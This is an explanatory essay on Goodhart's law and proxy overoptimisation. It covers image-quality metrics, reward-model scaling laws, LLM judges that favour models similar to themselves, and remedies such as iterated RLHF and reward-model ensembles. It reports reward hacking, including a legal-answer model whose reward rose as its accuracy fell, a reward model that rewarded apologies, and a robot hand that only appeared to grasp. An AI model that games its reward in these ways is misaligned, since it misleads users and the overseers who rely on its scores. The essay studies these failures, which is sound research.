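The errors add up to zero, so the proxy is right on average. The average absolute error is 1.4 points, and the correlation between proxy and human scores is 0.70, which many users would find acceptable. But D, the icon with the highest proxy score, has an error of 3, more than twice the average. By choosing D, the designer gets an icon that people would give a 6, only slightly above the set's average of 5.5, and misses A, which they would give an 8.

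The example is a little harsh, but the direction of the effect is general. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where human scores and errors both follow bell curves, are independent, and the errors average zero. A candidate with proxy score s then has an expected human score of

average + (s − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the human scores and E is the variance of the errors. In the example, V is 2.25 and E is 2.6, so a candidate with a proxy score of 9 would on average deserve 5.5 + 3.5 × 0.46, or about 7.1. More than half of its apparent advantage is error.

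Under this formula, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected human score, so optimisation would bring smaller gains than expected but do no harm. Harm comes when the proxy's errors grow as the candidates become more extreme. For example, if longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. An assistant trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers even after people stop preferring longer ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

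### Image scores as training targets

*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when image-similarity scores become targets. In each test, a program started with a damaged copy of a photograph and changed its pixels to improve the copy's score against the original. The program greatly improved each of the 17 scores when optimising for it, but many of the final pictures looked worse than the damaged copy. The scores that led to these worse pictures discard some information about a picture, so pictures that look very different to people can score almost the same.

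The researchers then used each of eleven scores to train networks for four tasks: removing noise from photographs, sharpening blurred ones, enlarging small ones, and compressing them. Twenty-five people compared the results in pairs. Training on many of the scores produced worse pictures than training on a plain average of pixel differences, even though those scores had predicted people's ratings well on existing datasets. One popular score, MS-SSIM, predicted those ratings far better than pixel differences did, but training on it gave no significant advantage on any of the four tasks.

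LPIPS and DISTS, which compare pictures by their representations inside a recognition network, produced the best results on every job except removing noise. Ding and colleagues, who developed DISTS but not LPIPS, also checked whether each score ranked the eleven networks for a job in the same order as people did. For LPIPS, the rank correlation was above 0.7 on every job. For the nine scores other than LPIPS and DISTS, 33 of the 36 correlations were below 0.5. Part of the reason is that the network trained on a score also ranked first by that score in 43 of 44 cases.

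The damage differed from score to score. Networks trained on scores that rely heavily on local changes in brightness added ripples beside edges, while networks trained on another score added white dots. In each case, the damage was of a kind that barely affects the score.

Image generators show the same problem. Developers usually judge them by FID, which compares the representations of thousands of generated pictures with those of real photographs inside an older network called Inception. If the representation were a single number, the distance would be

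(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation for the real photographs, and m₂ and s₂ are those for the generated pictures. A lower FID is better, and a fresh set of real photographs gets 1.68.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained image generators directly on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and reached 0.72. By FID, the generated pictures were more like real photographs than other real photographs were. But in a study with 2,929 votes from 17 people, the best generator, which had an FID of 0.77, still lost to real photographs. People did prefer the trained generators to the originals in all three families tested.

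Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the optimisation too far, using training steps a hundred times larger than usual. The generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its pictures developed obvious flaws and unnatural colours. On a broader measure that averages over six networks, the generated pictures were about 14 times as far from the reference photographs as fresh real photographs are before this training, and about 51 times as far after it.

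Recent work on other scores has had mixed results. *GDRO* (2026) shows generated pictures that received the maximum training score but had lost most of their detail. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) reports that training photo-enlarging programs on one quality score raised that score but worsened most other quality measures. *Z-Reward* (2026), however, reports that training a generator on its score produced pictures that people also preferred in blind comparisons. The training score rises in both the good and the bad cases, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart.

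### Reward models

Reward models predict people's choices between answers. Developers can optimise an assistant against a reward model, but too much of this training can make the assistant worse. Measuring how much is too much would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and checked whether the large model's score rose too.

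One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The distance d between the kept answers and ordinary ones is √(log n − (n − 1)/n), and Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed

score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of 10 answers then gives a score of 0.83, and the best of 148 gives 1.0. The best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. Multiplied out, the score is αd − βd², and once d passes 2 in this example, βd² grows faster than αd. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant itself, produced a similar rise and fall.

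Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the benefit of additional comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each smaller model, the researchers found the highest score that could be reached by selecting the best of up to 8,192 answers.

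This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. In theory, growth is this slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and can do no more than identify the best of them. The best of m random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The exact curve is less certain, since log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, but either way a developer needs many more comparisons for each further gain.

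Both studies used a model in place of people, so the judgements didn't include changes of mind or oversights caused by tiredness. The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in assistants trained directly on preference data, when GPT-4 judged the answers.

One reward model described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the model at the end of training got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training,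 and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader might well have trusted them more.

### Models that judge other models

Developers also use one language model to grade another's answers, because grading by people is slow. The judging model is likely to miss mistakes it would make itself. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts those 70 plus any wrong answer it would have given itself. If it would have made 20 of the system's 30 mistakes, it gives the system a score of 90%, and if it would have made five, 75%.

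Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested for this with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 difficult exam questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

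Their similarity measure is a variant of error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. If one model gives two options 80% and 20% and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. As with κ, the researchers then correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Klein and colleagues note that their warnings about noise in κ also apply to this variant, though noise should matter little with thousands of questions.

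The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

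Choosing a judge from another company may not avoid this problem. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and the results are correlations. Nobody has yet tested whether a judge's marks change when it is made less similar to the model it is judging but kept equally capable. If the pattern holds for current models, a second strong model's approval will be weak evidence in the cases where people most want help with checking.

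### Should a proxy copy people's mistakes?

The errors so far have been in the proxy's predictions of human judgements, but the judgements themselves can also be wrong. To illustrate this with the icon table, suppose the "human score" column is instead the real quality of ten legal answers, and the errors are those of human raters who are too impressed by long, confident writing. A proxy that predicted these raters perfectly would give D a 9 and choose it, although A is the best answer, so making the proxy more accurate about the raters wouldn't help.

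A proxy without the raters' mistakes would select A, but it would not show that clients would trust D more, which a law firm would want to know.

Whether a proxy should reproduce human mistakes depends on its use. A designer checking how people might misread a design needs a proxy that makes the same mistakes they do. Questions of taste have no mistakes to leave out. A developer training an assistant to write code wants code that works, regardless of what raters think of it. An ordinary assistant used as a judge may suit none of these purposes, because post-training removes some human mistakes and can introduce other mistakes.

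For some tasks, a developer could use both a model of human judgement and an independent test. With code, a model of the raters could predict which programs they will approve, and running the programs would show which ones work. Raters need help judging the programs that they approve but that then fail. This is harder for legal or medical advice, where an independent test is expensive or doesn't exist.

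The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats raters' mistakes as a separate research problem. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists limited attention, biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons people's ratings may be systematically wrong. The problem is worse when the model has knowledge the rater lacks; for example, someone reading code may be unable to tell whether it will run. AISI assumes that each answer has a real quality that someone could in principle discover, which is true of code but less clearly true of moral questions.

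Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which people rated the movements of a robotic hand, and the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own simulations leave out this kind of failure, because they replace human raters with a large reward model whose preferences count as correct by definition. Studies that do this can therefore measure how far a proxy departs from its raters' judgements, but not how wrong those judgements are.

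### Which remedies have worked

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as ending the training sooner, and didn't raise the large model's score at a given distance from that behaviour. Stopping early requires knowing when the human score has peaked, which can't be determined from the proxy's score.

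Developers can instead collect new ratings as they go. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again using a reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected choices between the current assistant's answers, used them to retrain the assistant's reward model, and trained the assistant again. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the choices from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original assistant each time was the safest option, because assistants that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

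Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggested that each extra round of optimisation adds less than the one before. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same amount of optimisation over k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

Another remedy is to combine several proxies, so that one can correct another's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially if the five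 came from different pretraining runs.

It didn't remove the mistakes that all five shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused stock formats, and summaries still became too long when the training rewarded quality and too short when it rewarded factual accuracy. The arithmetic explains why. If S is the variance of the error that the proxies share, and I is the variance of each one's independent error, the average of k proxies has an error variance of

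S + I / k

In the icon example, the error variance was 2.6. If five such proxies shared half of that variance, averaging them would reduce it to 1.3 + 1.3 / 5 = 1.56, and no number of proxies could bring it below 1.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for language models: as the ensemble grows, training converges on whatever the reward models score highly on average, including any bias they share.

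Proxies that differ more should share fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested this by training image generators against different networks and checking the results with CLIP, which had played no part in the training. Measured with CLIP, the original generator's pictures were 23 times as far from the reference photographs as fresh real photographs are. Training on Inception alone reduced this to 21. Adding two networks that had learned in quite different ways reduced it to about 10, which is still far from real photographs, and FID was nearly as good as with Inception alone. CLIP isn't a fully independent check, because one of the added networks, like CLIP, had learned from captions.

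A designer choosing among icons may only need to show people several of the proxy's highest-scoring ones. In the example, the top four include A, so a small panel would probably find it. When the optimisation is much stronger, as in training, all the top-scoring answers may share the same flaw. To correct the proxy with a sample of human judgements, a developer must then collect those judgements on the optimised answers.

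None of these remedies deals with mistakes that the raters share. New ratings from the same kind of people will contain the same mistakes, and additional reward models trained on those ratings will learn them. AISI suggests giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' answers, letting raters discuss or take longer, and letting them question the model, but it presents these as open questions. Pooling, at least, has the same limit as combining proxies, since it can't remove a bias that every rater has. AISI also proposes having one copy of a model point out the flaws in another copy's argument. That could reveal a mistake every rater would otherwise miss, provided people can tell which copy is right.
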